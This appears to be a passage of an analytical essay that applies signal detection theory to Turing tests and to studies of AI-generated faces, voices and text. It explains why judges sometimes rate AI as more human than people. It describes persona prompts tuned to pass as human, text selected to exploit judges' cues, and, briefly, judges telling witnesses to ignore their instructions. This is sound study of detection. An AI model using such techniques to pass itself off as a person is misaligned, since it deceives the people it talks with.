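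In all these comparisons, the researchers changed how the AI wrote but did not ask the human witnesses to change their style, for example by dropping their apostrophes or keeping to five words. Whenever judges compared the persona with people, the two therefore differed in both style and source.

Jones and Bergen consider whether GPT-4.5 succeeded through "cheap tricks" of grammar and vocabulary. They accept that style is part of the explanation but argue that it can't be all of it, because the AI had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This doesn't follow if the real person wasn't using the same tricks, because a superficial feature can decide a comparison when only one side has it. Similarly, strong enough tails can make a 5 cm line look longer than a 7 cm one.

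### The missing group of human witnesses

Separating style from source takes a two-by-two design, with people and an AI each writing in an ordinary style and in the persona's style. The 2025 replication comes closest. Its readers supplied three of the four pass rates, if GPT-4o's MINIMAL prompt counts as ordinary:

| | Ordinary instructions | Persona's style |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | Not tested |
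| GPT-4o | 30% | 84% |

The persona raised GPT-4o's pass rate by 1.52 standard deviations. The headline comparison runs diagonally across the table, from people with ordinary instructions to GPT-4o with the persona. What it means depends on how often people would pass if they wrote like the persona:

| People in the persona's style | d' within that style | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | +1.14 | The style helps people and GPT-4o equally, and readers can still tell them apart |
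| 84% | 0 | The style hides the difference between people and GPT-4o |
| 73% | −0.38 | The style helps only GPT-4o, which seems more human than people who write the same way |
| 60% | −0.74 | The style makes people seem less human, perhaps because they imitate it badly |

If slang makes readers apply a laxer standard, it should do so for everyone who uses it, because readers can't see who is typing. The simplest version of the bias account therefore predicts a figure of about 98%. GPT-4's lead would then result from comparing witnesses whose style made them more likely to be judged human with witnesses who didn't have that style.

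A figure below 84% would count against that account. If people and GPT-4o write in the same style, any standard that depends only on style is the same for both, so the single-criterion argument applies again. GPT-4o could then pass as human more often than people do only if it seemed more human for some reason other than style, or if people varied much more than GPT-4o.

Miller and Wolford filled the corresponding gap in the memory experiments by putting theme words on some of the lists. People called 97% of those words "old", compared with 81% of the theme words they hadn't heard. Within each kind of word, studied words were called "old" clearly more often than unstudied ones, even though unstudied theme words had been called "old" more often than studied related words in the original experiment. Human witnesses might not follow the same pattern since, unlike theme words, they would have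 to act a part.

This design would be harder to run with witnesses than with words. The persona prompt sets a character and an attitude as well as a style. Human witnesses could be given the same prompt, but they might forget the instructions halfway through a chat or overdo the slang. It would be simpler to edit finished transcripts. A program could put the human witnesses' messages into lowercase and remove their full stops and apostrophes, or tidy up Dragon's messages, and new readers could then judge the edited and original versions. This would test the effect of typing style while keeping the content the same, but it wouldn't test the effect of brevity or attitude. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* calls for experiments that vary features of the transcripts systematically.

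Two recent studies cover parts of the design. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) asked 21 people to write opinion pieces about remote work with help from a chatbot, and warned half of them that an AI detector would scan the result. Judges saw one piece from each group and chose which a human had written. They picked the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach found no difference between the groups in vocabulary, sentence structure or any other feature measured. The result suggests that instructions to the writer can affect how human a text seems. But the statistical test treated the comparisons as independent, and with only 21 writers, one or two convincing writers could account for the gap. All the writers had AI help, so the study varied the instructions but not the source.

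*The human-authorship halo* (2025) had GPT-4 write short exercises in named literary styles, modelled on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and showed them to people under different authorship labels. This design controls style much more closely than the Turing tests do, but participants judged the quality of the writing, not who wrote it.

Even the full two-by-two design wouldn't show whether slang makes readers apply a laxer standard or makes a witness seem more human, since both explanations predict the same four pass rates. It might help to warn half the readers in advance, as in the memory experiments, that some AIs are instructed to type like teenagers. Readers who had deliberately allowed for slang could then stop, while a witness who simply seemed human might still seem so, much as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But the warning would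 also tell readers that slang is weaker evidence of a person than they had thought, so a drop in the persona's pass rate could mean that they had changed their standard or that they had learned something about AIs.

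## How can judges notice a difference and read it the wrong way round?

A judge can notice that one witness types in slang and another in full sentences, yet still be wrong about which is the machine. This happens when a feature differs between people and AIs but the judge associates it with the wrong group. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes a negative d' as reversed performance.

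The students who read the 2023 transcripts had a d' of −0.57 for telling people from Dragon. Reversing all their verdicts would give a d' of +0.57, which is better than the +0.42 of the judges who had questioned the witnesses themselves. If the students had been guessing, their d' would have been zero, and reversing their verdicts would not have changed it.

A guesser can also get a negative d' by chance. Someone who guesses about 50 people and 50 AIs will have a d' below −0.25 roughly one time in six. But the average over a hundred such guessers should be within about 0.05 of zero, and a second group's average is as likely to be above zero as below it, whereas a real reversal should recur with new judges.

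Most judges use several cues at once, and some of those cues may point the right way. Suppose that the cues vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let δ be how much more of a cue people show than AIs do, w the weight that the judge gives it as a sign of a person, and n² the variance that everything else adds to the judge's impression. Then

d' = Σwδ ÷ √(Σw² + n²)

If AIs use more slang than people by one standard deviation, δ is −1. A judge who relies on slang alone and takes it as a sign of a person has a d' of −1, or −0.71 if other influences add as much variance as the slang does. If people also show more of a second cue, such as typing errors, by one standard deviation, a judge who treats both as equally strong signs of a person has a d' of zero, despite having noticed two real differences. Cues unrelated to the source also pull d' toward zero. This may have happened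 to the participants in Yan and colleagues' group chats, who judged by speed and fluency.

### Faces that seem more human than real ones

The clearest case of a reversal comes from photographs of faces. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) first reanalysed another team's data, in which 315 people had judged whether faces were real or made by StyleGAN2, an image generator. People judged 69.5% of the White AI faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of the real White faces, and their average d' was −0.59. There was no reversal for non-White faces, where people judged 50.5% of the AI faces and 51.3% of the real ones to be human.

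Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, all White Americans. Each participant saw 50 real and 50 AI faces, one at a time, judged whether each was human or AI, and rated their confidence. They judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human, and their average d' was −0.49. Four of the five faces most often judged human were AI-generated, and four of the five most often judged AI were real.

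These values are averages of each person's own d'. The pooled pass rates, the only ones the San Diego papers provide, would give −0.46 and −0.38, so the students' −0.57 for Dragon is a somewhat larger reversal than either.

Different curve widths can't plausibly explain the result. Real faces were judged human only slightly more than half the time, so the average real face was barely above the criterion. For real faces to seem more human than AI faces on average, they would have to vary about 9 times as much in the older data and 15 times as much in the new data.

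The reversal has also appeared with a newer generator, StyleGAN3. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested two groups of about 60 ordinary participants and found average d' values of −0.49 and −0.47. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, had a d' of 0.02. When other ordinary participants saw a real and a synthetic face side by side, they picked out the synthetic one only 42% of the time.

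Gray and colleagues also gave new participants five minutes of training, in which they pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline and gave feedback on practice faces. Trained ordinary participants had a d' of −0.07, not clearly different from zero, and trained super-recognisers had a d' of +0.74. If the training had simply taught ordinary participants to swap their labels, their d' should have been near +0.5. It seems more likely that they learned to use the flaws as a new cue but kept misreading the old ones.

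### Were people more confident when they were wrong?

Confidence can also help distinguish a reversal from guessing. In the signal detection model, a judge is more confident when the impression is further from the criterion. The most confident verdicts are therefore the most likely to be right when the judge has a positive d', but the most likely to be wrong when the judge has the labels swapped.

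A judge with a d' of −0.57, a criterion halfway between the two curves and an even mix of witnesses is right 39% of the time overall. Accuracy is 43% when the judge's impression is half a standard deviation from the criterion, and 24% when it is two standard deviations away. A guesser would be right 50% of the time at every level of confidence.

In Miller and colleagues' experiment, more confident participants made more errors on AI faces (a correlation of 0.39) and fewer on real ones (−0.24). These correlations are weak evidence of a reversal, because they would also appear if confident people answered "human" more often.

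Miller and colleagues therefore also calculated each person's meta-d', the d' that would account for how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It is positive for people who are more confident when they are right and negative for people who are more confident when they are wrong. It was negative for 59% of participants, which is weak evidence by itself because about half of pure guessers would also get a negative value. The better evidence is that people with a lower d' tended to have a lower meta-d' too (a correlation of 0.48), and that 51% of participants were below zero on both.

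*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports a similar result for text. Participants saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI, and said which was which. Among those who got no feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose, dropping below 50% at the highest confidence level. Participants who got feedback were more often right when they were very confident.

But misplaced confidence doesn't prove that d' is negative. Ivory and colleagues' participants could tell real voices from cloned ones slightly better than chance, yet on one measure their confidence was a worse than random guide to whether they were right. (The finding is shaky, because their average confidence was slightly higher for correct answers.)

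### What people misread in the faces

In a second experiment, Miller and colleagues recruited 610 people to rate the same faces, with each person rating one of 14 attributes. The raters didn't know that any of the faces were AI-generated, and the researchers excluded those who guessed. The ratings therefore show how the AI faces differed from the human ones to people who weren't trying to tell them apart.

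The researchers combined these ratings with the verdicts from the first experiment in a lens model. For each attribute, the model estimates how much real and AI faces differ, and how strongly the attribute predicts a verdict of "human". Multiplying the two gives the attribute's contribution to people's ability to tell the faces apart. A negative product means people read the attribute the wrong way round.

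People misread three attributes. The AI faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones, and participants in the first experiment had tended to judge faces with those qualities human. Together these attributes contributed −0.67 in standardised units to the effect of a face's source on the verdicts, and proportions alone contributed −0.47. People read attractiveness, symmetry and lighting correctly, which contributed +0.37. They did not use some other real differences, such as how distinctive a face was. The overall effect of source was −0.41, and about half of that (−0.22) remained after the researchers allowed for all 14 attributes.

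A classifier that used only the average ratings of the 14 attributes identified 94% of the faces correctly. Unlike the participants, it had the advantage of learning from labelled faces and using ratings averaged across about 20 people. Still, all of its information came from what people could see, so the participants' problem was how they interpreted it.

Miller and colleagues argue that the AI-generated White faces look unusually typical because the generator reproduces the most common patterns in its training photographs, about 69% of which showed White people. They suggest that the same could happen with AI-generated text, but they didn't test this. The face evidence is also correlational, because nobody altered a face's proportions to see whether fewer people then judged it human.

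### AI faces and voices without a reversal

Ivory and colleagues used faces from Adobe Firefly, which uses a different method called diffusion, and found no reversal. Their 172 participants had an average d' of 0.85. People rated these AI faces slightly more distinctive than real faces, whereas Miller and colleagues' AI faces had been rated less distinctive. Whether a reversal occurs may therefore depend on how a generator's faces differ from real ones. However, Ivory and colleagues first showed participants labelled examples of both kinds and gave them practice trials with feedback. Since Gray and colleagues' training removed a reversal in five minutes, this preparation may have removed one here.

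Cloned voices are a useful comparison because each clone closely copies one person. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each. Fifty listeners judged the real voices human 62% of the time and the clones 58%, for a d' of 0.10, which wasn't clearly different from zero. In a second experiment the rates were 72% and 70%, and d' was 0.13. Ivory and colleagues used the same recordings and found a d' of 0.20.

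Lavan and colleagues' listeners leaned toward "human" in both comparisons with clones (c was −0.29 and −0.65), about as strongly as many of the judges in the San Diego tests, but no reversal followed. With clones there was probably little consistent difference to misread. Listeners did much better with generic AI voices, which weren't modelled on anyone in particular. They judged 41% of them and 81% of the real voices human in the first experiment, for a d' of 1.30. (The paper gives 2.93 for the second experiment, but the published rates of 72% and 39% imply about 0.86.)

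The same 40 real recordings were judged human 81% of the time when the AI voices were generic and 62% of the time when the AI voices were clones. So how human a real person seems can depend heavily on the other witnesses in the experiment.

Not every study of voices agrees. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, which tested AI-generated mindfulness exercises, reports that some AI voices seemed more human than real ones. Its explanation is that calm synthetic voices may suit that kind of recording.

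### Text selected to match what judges expect

Researchers have deliberately produced this reversal in text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge 7,600 personal profiles like those on dating, job and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, people were right only 50% to 52% of the time. But they agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce, so they weren't guessing.

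People correctly treated nonsensical and repetitive writing as signs of AI, since AI profiles had more of both. But they were also 5% more likely to attribute a profile with grammatical problems to an AI, although such profiles were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. They made the same mistake with long words and unusual word pairs. Talk of family and the use of "I" made a profile seem human but were about equally common in human and AI profiles. Jakesch and colleagues calculate that people could have been right 58.8% of the time if they had used only the valid cues. Instead, the valid and misleading cues largely cancelled out, as in the example of slang and typing errors.

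The researchers then trained classifiers to predict people's verdicts and used them to select the AI profiles that should seem most human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the real profiles and 51.6% of unselected AI profiles. The d' for real profiles was −0.36 against the selected AI profiles and zero against the unselected ones. The judges were much like the earlier ones and used much the same cues. Selection had turned uninformative cues, such as family talk, into misleading ones, because the selected AI profiles had more of them than the real profiles did.

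Jones and Bergen did something similar by hand when they revised the persona prompt in response to judges' verdicts. Any rule that judges follow can be exploited in this way, even a sound one. If AIs usually write more formally than people, formality is a good sign of an AI. But it stops helping judges once an AI writes as informally as people do, and it misleads them once the AI writes more informally than people.

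### Asking for the AI as well as the human

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate two reasons why a judge might fail to tell people from AIs. The difference might be missing from the text, which they call a failure of encoding, or it might be there but judges might not use it, which they call a failure of readout. They used answers to the *Strange Stories* test, in which people explain why a character in a short story lied, joked or misunderstood something. All the answers were correct, so judges couldn't identify the AI from its mistakes. The models weren't told to imitate a person.

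The researchers paired a person's answer with one from GPT-4 in 119 cases and with one from GPT-5 in 120. They showed each pair in both orders, and asked some judges to pick the AI's answer and others to pick the human's. The 3,824 human judges gave one verdict each, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained its own answers.

The texts contained plenty of evidence about which answer was human. A statistical model using 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the human answer in 98% of the GPT-4 pairs and 93% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-4's answers were longer, more repetitive and freer of errors than people's. GPT-5's were about as long as people's but had denser punctuation and fewer errors.

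Human judges had a positive d' throughout, though it was much lower for GPT-5's answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published values.

| Judge | AI answers by | d' when asked for the AI | d' when asked for the human | Average | Pull toward the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | −0.16 | 0.95 |
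| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 2.05 | 0.04 |

GPT-4 favoured the longer answer whether it was asked to pick the human or the AI. The longer answer was usually the AI's, so GPT-4 tended to be right when asked "which is the AI?" and wrong when asked "which is the human?", where its d' was −1.11. That score looks like a severe reversal, but if GPT-4 had been following a mistaken rule that longer answers come from people, it would have picked the shorter answer when asked for the AI, and its d' would have been negative for both questions.

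The last two columns separate these possibilities. Suppose that a judge's knowledge of the source contributes k to d' whichever question it faces, and that a fixed preference for the AI's kind of answer contributes p. The preference helps when the judge has to find the AI and hurts when it has to find the human:

d' (asked for the AI) = k + p

d' (asked for the human) = k − p

So k is the average of the two values and p is half the difference between them. For GPT-4, p is 0.95 and k is only −0.16. Nearly all of its apparent reversal came from a preference unrelated to who wrote the answer. Asking judges only to pick the human would not have revealed this.

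People also had a slight pull toward the AI's answer, so asking them only for the human would understate what they knew. (None of these values is directly comparable with a d' for one witness at a time, because comparing two texts makes the task easier. The method also can't produce values above about 2.56, so GPT-5 was fairly close to the ceiling.)

Zhao and colleagues also checked which features predicted each judge's choices. Their "overlap" score measures whether a judge relied on the features that distinguished the two sources, and their "alignment" score measures whether the judge also read those features in the right direction. When GPT-4 had to find the human, its overlap was 0.84 and its alignment was −0.76. People relied on much the same features, with an overlap of 0.82, but their alignment was +0.70. If the features vary independently and nothing else affects the verdict, then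 by the formula for several cues, d' equals alignment times the best d' that the features allow.

With GPT-5's answers, people's alignment fell to 0.62 when they had to find the AI and to 0.35 when they had to find the human. They still gave considerable weight to length, which no longer distinguished AI answers from human ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were using rules that had worked on older models. In line with this, frequent chatbot users who had to find the AI made better use of punctuation and typing errors. Outdated rules lowered people's d' here without making it negative, perhaps because the difference in length had disappeared but not reversed.

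It isn't clear whether a fixed preference also explains GPT-4's verdicts on the San Diego transcripts, where its d' for people against Dragon was −0.94. Dragon wrote very short messages, so a preference for long text is an unlikely cause, but GPT-4 might have favoured some other quality. The prompt asked only for a verdict of "Human" or "AI", so GPT-4's answers can't be compared with its answers to another version of the question.

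### The reasons judges gave for their verdicts

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, the researchers used GPT-4o to sort the judges' reasons into types. When the students, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged a witness to be human, they all most often cited plausible answers and an informal tone. Humour, personality and spelling mistakes were also common reasons. The most common reason for an "AI" verdict was that the responses seemed unnatural.

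The replication gave similar results, and Rathi and colleagues report two examples. One student was 100% confident that a witness was human because it used texting language such as "hbu" and "prob", but the witness was GPT-4o with the TIKTOK persona. In the other example, a judge was 100% confident that a real person was an AI, partly because the judge thought nobody would bring chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner.

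Zhao and colleagues found that people's explanations of their choices were reasonably accurate for this kind of task, though such explanations aren't always a good guide to how people decide. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the features that the students mentioned matched the ones that predicted their choices at about 0.63 for the GPT-4 pairs. When GPT-4 was the judge, the figure was between 0.10 and 0.18. GPT-5 reached only 0.30, despite being by far the best judge. For example, it described detailed answers as a sign of AI but was more likely to attribute them to people. The students' reasons therefore deserve more weight than GPT-4's, even though the two lists of reasons look alike.

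The persona prompt supplied the informality, spelling mistakes and plausible character that judges say they look for in a person. Some students in the first experiment seem to have noticed this. Many reported that they began by checking for formality and correct grammar, but later came to see excessive informality and misplaced slang as signs of an AI. Their accuracy rose slightly over the 50 transcripts, although nobody told them which verdicts were right. The students in the replication showed no such improvement.

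### Were these cues misleading in the chats?

Misread cues can explain the reversal only if Dragon's transcripts showed more of them than the human transcripts did. The published evidence on this is indirect. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, analysed 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's 2025 test. GPT-5 rated every conversation for 32 traits, and a simple statistical model using these ratings classified 77% of the witnesses correctly.

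In a shorter version with 16 traits, brief and casual replies were the strongest sign of a person (a weight of 1.37), followed by typing errors (0.71) and lowercase (0.47). But idiomatic phrasing (−0.73), playful humour (−0.31) and slang (−0.22) were signs of an AI, so "informal tone" includes signs of both. If the weights are right, judges who counted slang and jokes as human were reading them the wrong way round.

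The weights should be interpreted with some caution. Each one describes a trait's effect when the other traits are held constant, so people might still have used more slang than the AIs on average. Some of the AIs had no persona, and the ratings came from GPT-5, which may not rate slang and humour as a student would.

The statistical detector classified 69% of the 2023 transcripts correctly (a d' of about 1 if its errors were evenly balanced). This is weaker evidence than the ratings of faces, which came from people, because there is no reason to think that readers notice the shifts in probability that the detector measured.

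A simpler measure, the probability that a small language model assigned to the witness's words, could be closer to what readers sense. It classified 62% of all the transcripts correctly but only 47% of Dragon's. Dragon's messages were about as predictable as people's, while ELIZA's and GPT-3.5's tended to be more predictable. Readers sensitive to predictability might therefore have found Dragon more human than the other AIs, but this wouldn't make it seem more human than people.

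No experiment has changed only the cues in these transcripts. Hasan and colleagues come close, but with new conversations. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to score higher on their 16 traits, and 69 people then chatted with pairs of models that played hospital patients. The trained model was judged more human in 62% of its comparisons, compared with 54% for the untrained version and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. Because no people played patients, the experiment can't show whether the traits would make a model seem more human than a real person.

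The replication's prompts changed the cues in actual Turing tests. But each prompt changed the character, attitude, spelling and length of the replies all at once, so the pass rates can't show which of these the students misread.

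## What changes when the judge must choose between a human and a machine?

A judge who assesses one witness at a time can call all of them human. In a forced choice, the judge faces two witnesses, knows that one is a person and the other is an AI, and must say which is the person. Turing's original game had this form. A general tendency to answer "human" can't affect the result, because the judge must give that answer exactly once.

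### Why the lean cancels out

Let x_H and x_A be how human the person and the AI seem to the judge. A judge who is inclined to see people everywhere adds some amount b to both impressions, and picks the right witness when

x_H + b > x_A + b

The b on each side cancels. The criterion also disappears, because the judge compares the witnesses with each other rather than with a fixed standard. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore describe forced-choice tasks as suitable only for measuring sensitivity.

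The formula for d' comes from the difference between the two impressions. If each has a standard deviation of 1 and they vary independently, the difference has an average of d' and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The judge is right whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

proportion correct = Φ(d' ÷ √2)

d' = √2 × z(proportion correct)

With a d' of 1, a judge is right 76% of the time in a forced choice, compared with 69% for an unbiased judge who sees one witness at a time. Percentages from the two kinds of test therefore aren't directly comparable. The d' values are only roughly comparable, because the two impressions in a forced choice come from the same judge and often from the same questions. If the impressions rise and fall together, their difference varies less, and the formula overstates the size of d' but still gives the correct sign.

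Forced choice also closes the loophole of unequal widths. If s_H and s_A are the standard deviations for people and the AI, and m_H and m_A the averages, then

proportion correct = Φ((m_H − m_A) ÷ √(s_H² + s_A²))

The widths appear only in the denominator, which is always positive, so they can bring accuracy closer to 50% but can't move it past 50%. They can move it past 50% with single verdicts, as in the earlier example where people varied twice as much as the AI. In a forced choice, the same judges would pick the person 55% of the time.

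This assumes bell curves. If a fifth of the human witnesses were so stiff that they lost every comparison, and the rest seemed exactly as human as the AI, judges would pick the AI as the human 60% of the time.

### The three-party tests

The forced-choice results for GPT-4.5 first appeared in Jones and Bergen's 2025 preprint. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a third test with longer conversations.

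The first two tests used the same design, one with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and the other with 158 people from Prolific. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as a witness. The judge had a split screen with a person on one side and an AI on the other, and could message both for up to five minutes. The judge then chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The median round had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

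Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 with and without the persona of the introverted 19-year-old. Both versions of the prompt included the rules, recent news and things participants would have in common, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. They had chosen the persona and the two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona served as baselines. Each judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona only once, so a few gullible judges couldn't have produced its result.

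The table gives the percentage of games in which judges picked the AI as the human. The last column is calculated from the combined percentages.

| AI witness | Students | Prolific | Both | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | +0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | +0.51 |
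| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | +1.04 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | +1.14 |

Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, judges were right 27% of the time. Since z(0.27) is −0.61, d' is −0.87. That is a larger reversal than the students' −0.57 for Dragon, and this time neither a lean toward "human" nor a difference in widths can explain it. Skewed impressions of people are also an unlikely explanation, because 46% of the human witnesses would have to lose every time if the rest seemed just as human as GPT-4.5. The reversal appears in both groups (−0.71 for the students and −0.98 for the Prolific participants).

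LLaMa's 56% is harder to interpret because it averages two different results. The Prolific participants picked it over the person 65% of the time (d′ = −0.53), while the students did so 45% of the time (d′ = +0.16), a gap too large to attribute to chance. The students did better against every AI witness. Jones and Bergen suggest the students could draw on knowledge they shared with the human witnesses, such as current slang and places to eat on campus.

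In the third test, 205 new Prolific participants played 396 games that lasted 15 minutes and had nearly three times as many messages as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time (a d' of −0.33), LLaMa 56% (−0.20) and ELIZA 17% (+1.36). GPT-5's lead over humans was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 after correction). The extra time didn't make judges reliable at identifying GPT-5 or LLaMa, but it may have helped them. GPT-5's rate is well below the 76% for GPT-4.5 with the earlier Prolific group, but the model and the time limit both changed, so their effects can't be separated.

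Reversals are not typical of forced choice. Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests in which judges correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time, which corresponds to a d' above 1.8.

### Is 73% a pass?

Judges would pick a perfect imitation as the human half the time, because they couldn't tell the two witnesses apart. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if judges pick it at a rate not significantly below 50%, so GPT-4.5 passes easily at 73%. But judges who are wrong 73% of the time are responding to a real difference between the witnesses, just as they would be if they were right that often. Someone who knew about this pattern could name whichever witness seemed less human as the human, and correctly identify GPT-4.5 in nearly three games out of four.

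The same is true of the pairs that Hager and colleagues took from these games. If the original judges' verdicts on the pairs with a persona witness had been reversed, 60% would have been right, about the same as for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The differences also go beyond vocabulary. Across all the pairs, a classifier based on word frequencies did no better than chance, but a small language model trained on labelled examples was right 78% of the time.

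Jones and Bergen raise this objection themselves and reply that people differ in how human they seem, so if two real people competed, one might well have an advantage. A model that beats most people would then be like a person who is unusually good at the game.

A person who won 73% of their games against other people would be unusual, but how unusual depends on how much of the variation in impressions comes from lasting differences between witnesses rather than the luck of a particular conversation. If lasting differences account for half the variation, that person would be at about the 86th percentile. If they account for only a quarter, the person would be at about the 95th. So GPT-4.5 may well be within the human range. But the test pairs it with an ordinary person, and a judge could learn to tell an exceptionally convincing person from an ordinary one too. Being within the human range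 therefore wouldn't by itself make GPT-4.5 indistinguishable from the person it is paired with.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) explains that Turing used a different standard. He asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in a game between a man and a woman, in which the man pretends to be the woman. If judges of that game were wrong 30% of the time, a machine would need to fool them only 30% of the time. Jones and Bergen didn't run the man–woman game, so their results lack this benchmark, but 73% would beat it unless judges of that game were wrong at least as often.

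Whether 73% should count as passing therefore depends on what the test is for. A threshold of 50% is sensible if the concern is that a machine could pose as a person without being caught, and 73% is then a stronger result than 50%. But to support the claim that people and machines can't be told apart, the rate has to be close to 50%. GPT-4.5 misses that target by about as much as it would have with a rate of 27%, while LLaMa with the persona comes much closer.

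### Can a score of 50% hide a difference?

A machine could have a 50% pass rate in a three-party test even if judges notice differences between it and a human. Some judges may interpret those differences correctly while others mistake the machine's traits for human ones, and a single judge may do both. Jones and Bergen's claim that a machine with this pass rate is indistinguishable from a human is therefore too strong.

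Something like this seems to have happened in the Finnish test described in *Cultural Competence in Context*, which was also a forced choice. The final verdicts on GPT-5.2 were almost evenly split. But the judges also made 178 choices along the way, one after each question, and gave a reason for each. In 23 cases they cited a reply's colloquial Finnish, which they always took as a sign of a person. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. The researchers had asked a language model to write GPT-5.2's prompt, which called for everyday expressions and incomplete sentences.

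Judges did better, and were right more often than wrong, when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, or on what they knew about the technical limits of language models. The numbers are small, and the researchers sorted the reasons by hand, with only moderate agreement before they discussed the disputed cases. Still, a judge who reversed the rule about colloquial Finnish would have been right in 15 of the 17 cases with a definite choice.

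### What forced choice leaves in

Judges can still prefer one position, such as the left side of the screen or the first text they read. Landy notes that people often show this preference in forced-choice experiments, even though psychologists commonly call these tasks free of bias. In a forced choice, c measures this preference. GPT-4 showed one in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where it tended to pick the first answer.

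Suppose that a judge adds b to the impression of whoever is on the left. Then

proportion correct with the person on the left = Φ((d' + b) ÷ √2)

proportion correct with the person on the right = Φ((d' − b) ÷ √2)

A judge with a d' of −0.87 and a b of 1 is right 54% of the time when the person is on the left and 9% when the person is on the right. The average is about 32%, compared with 27% for a judge with the same d' and no side preference. If people appear equally often on each side, a side preference moves accuracy toward 50% but not past it, so it would make a reversal look smaller than it is.

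An attraction to one style is more of a problem. If a judge favours slang by an amount s, and only the AI uses it, the judge picks the AI when

x_A + s > x_H

Here s does not cancel, because it is added to only one side. Adding the persona moved d' by 1.38 for GPT-4.5 and by 0.64 for LLaMa. Forced choice can't show whether the persona made the models seem more human or gave judges some other reason to favour them. Forced choice does weaken one such reason, the wish to avoid insulting a real person, because a judge who calls one witness human must call the other a machine.

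Judges most often cited style as their reason (27% of reasons), followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Verdicts were most accurate when judges considered how directly a witness handled questions, or noticed that a witness didn't know something. Judges made small talk in 61% of games. The few who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore its instructions, were right most often, although they may just have been better judges. In the published version, Jones and Bergen accept that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play the persona.

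The GPT-4.5 result also doesn't show why GPT-4 did so well with people who read its transcripts. GPT-4.5 beat people in live conversation, but GPT-4 had not. Under the equal-width model, the pass rates in Jones and colleagues' 2024 test imply that judges forced to choose would have picked GPT-4 only about 40% of the time. None of the three-party tests compared people who read transcripts with people who held the conversations.

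People forced to choose between two texts don't necessarily favour the machine's, either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 people read pairs of online group discussions, one real and one simulated, and made 1,741 choices. They picked the real discussion 56% of the time when Llama 3 70B had written the other one and 66% of the time when GPT-4o had, which correspond to d' values of +0.21 and +0.58. They were judging whole discussions rather than one witness under questioning, so the results are only a loose guide to how readers would have chosen between Dragon and a person.

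## How reliable are these estimates, and what would test them better?

The d' values for the San Diego tests come from pass rates that combine many judges' verdicts. Combining verdicts tends to make a reversal look smaller than it is for a typical judge, so this can't explain why Dragon was judged human more often than people were. The size of the reversal is uncertain, though, mainly because the readers saw only 55 Dragon transcripts.

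### Pooling judges with different criteria

Suppose two judges both have a d' of 1, but one is strict (c = +1) and the other lax (c = −1). The strict judge passes 31% of the people and 7% of the AIs, and the lax judge passes 93% and 69%. On average, they pass 62% of the people and 38% of the AIs, which gives a d' of 0.62. The difference between their criteria makes the verdicts more variable, and d' measures the gap between people and AIs relative to that variability.

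If the judges' criteria follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of t, then

pooled d' = d' ÷ √(1 + t²)

When judges get their transcripts at random, as they did in the displaced tests, pooling moves d' toward zero but can't change its sign, because the divisor is never less than 1.

In the older face data, the pooled rates give a d' of −0.46, while the average of each person's own d' was −0.59. Differences in people's criteria would explain the whole gap if t were about 0.8, and the newer face data give almost the same value of t. If the criteria of the students who read the 2023 transcripts varied as much, their pooled d' of −0.57 would correspond to about −0.73 for a typical student.

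In the simulations in *Calculating estimates of sensitivity from group data* (Hautus, 1997), pooling everyone's judgements was less biased than averaging individual values when each person made few judgements, but more biased when each made many. The students read about 25 human transcripts each but only five or six of Dragon's. With a pass rate of 78%, roughly a quarter of them would have judged every Dragon transcript to be human, and they would have no finite individual value because z(1) is infinite.

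Jones and Bergen avoided infinite values in 2023 by adjusting every judge's rates:

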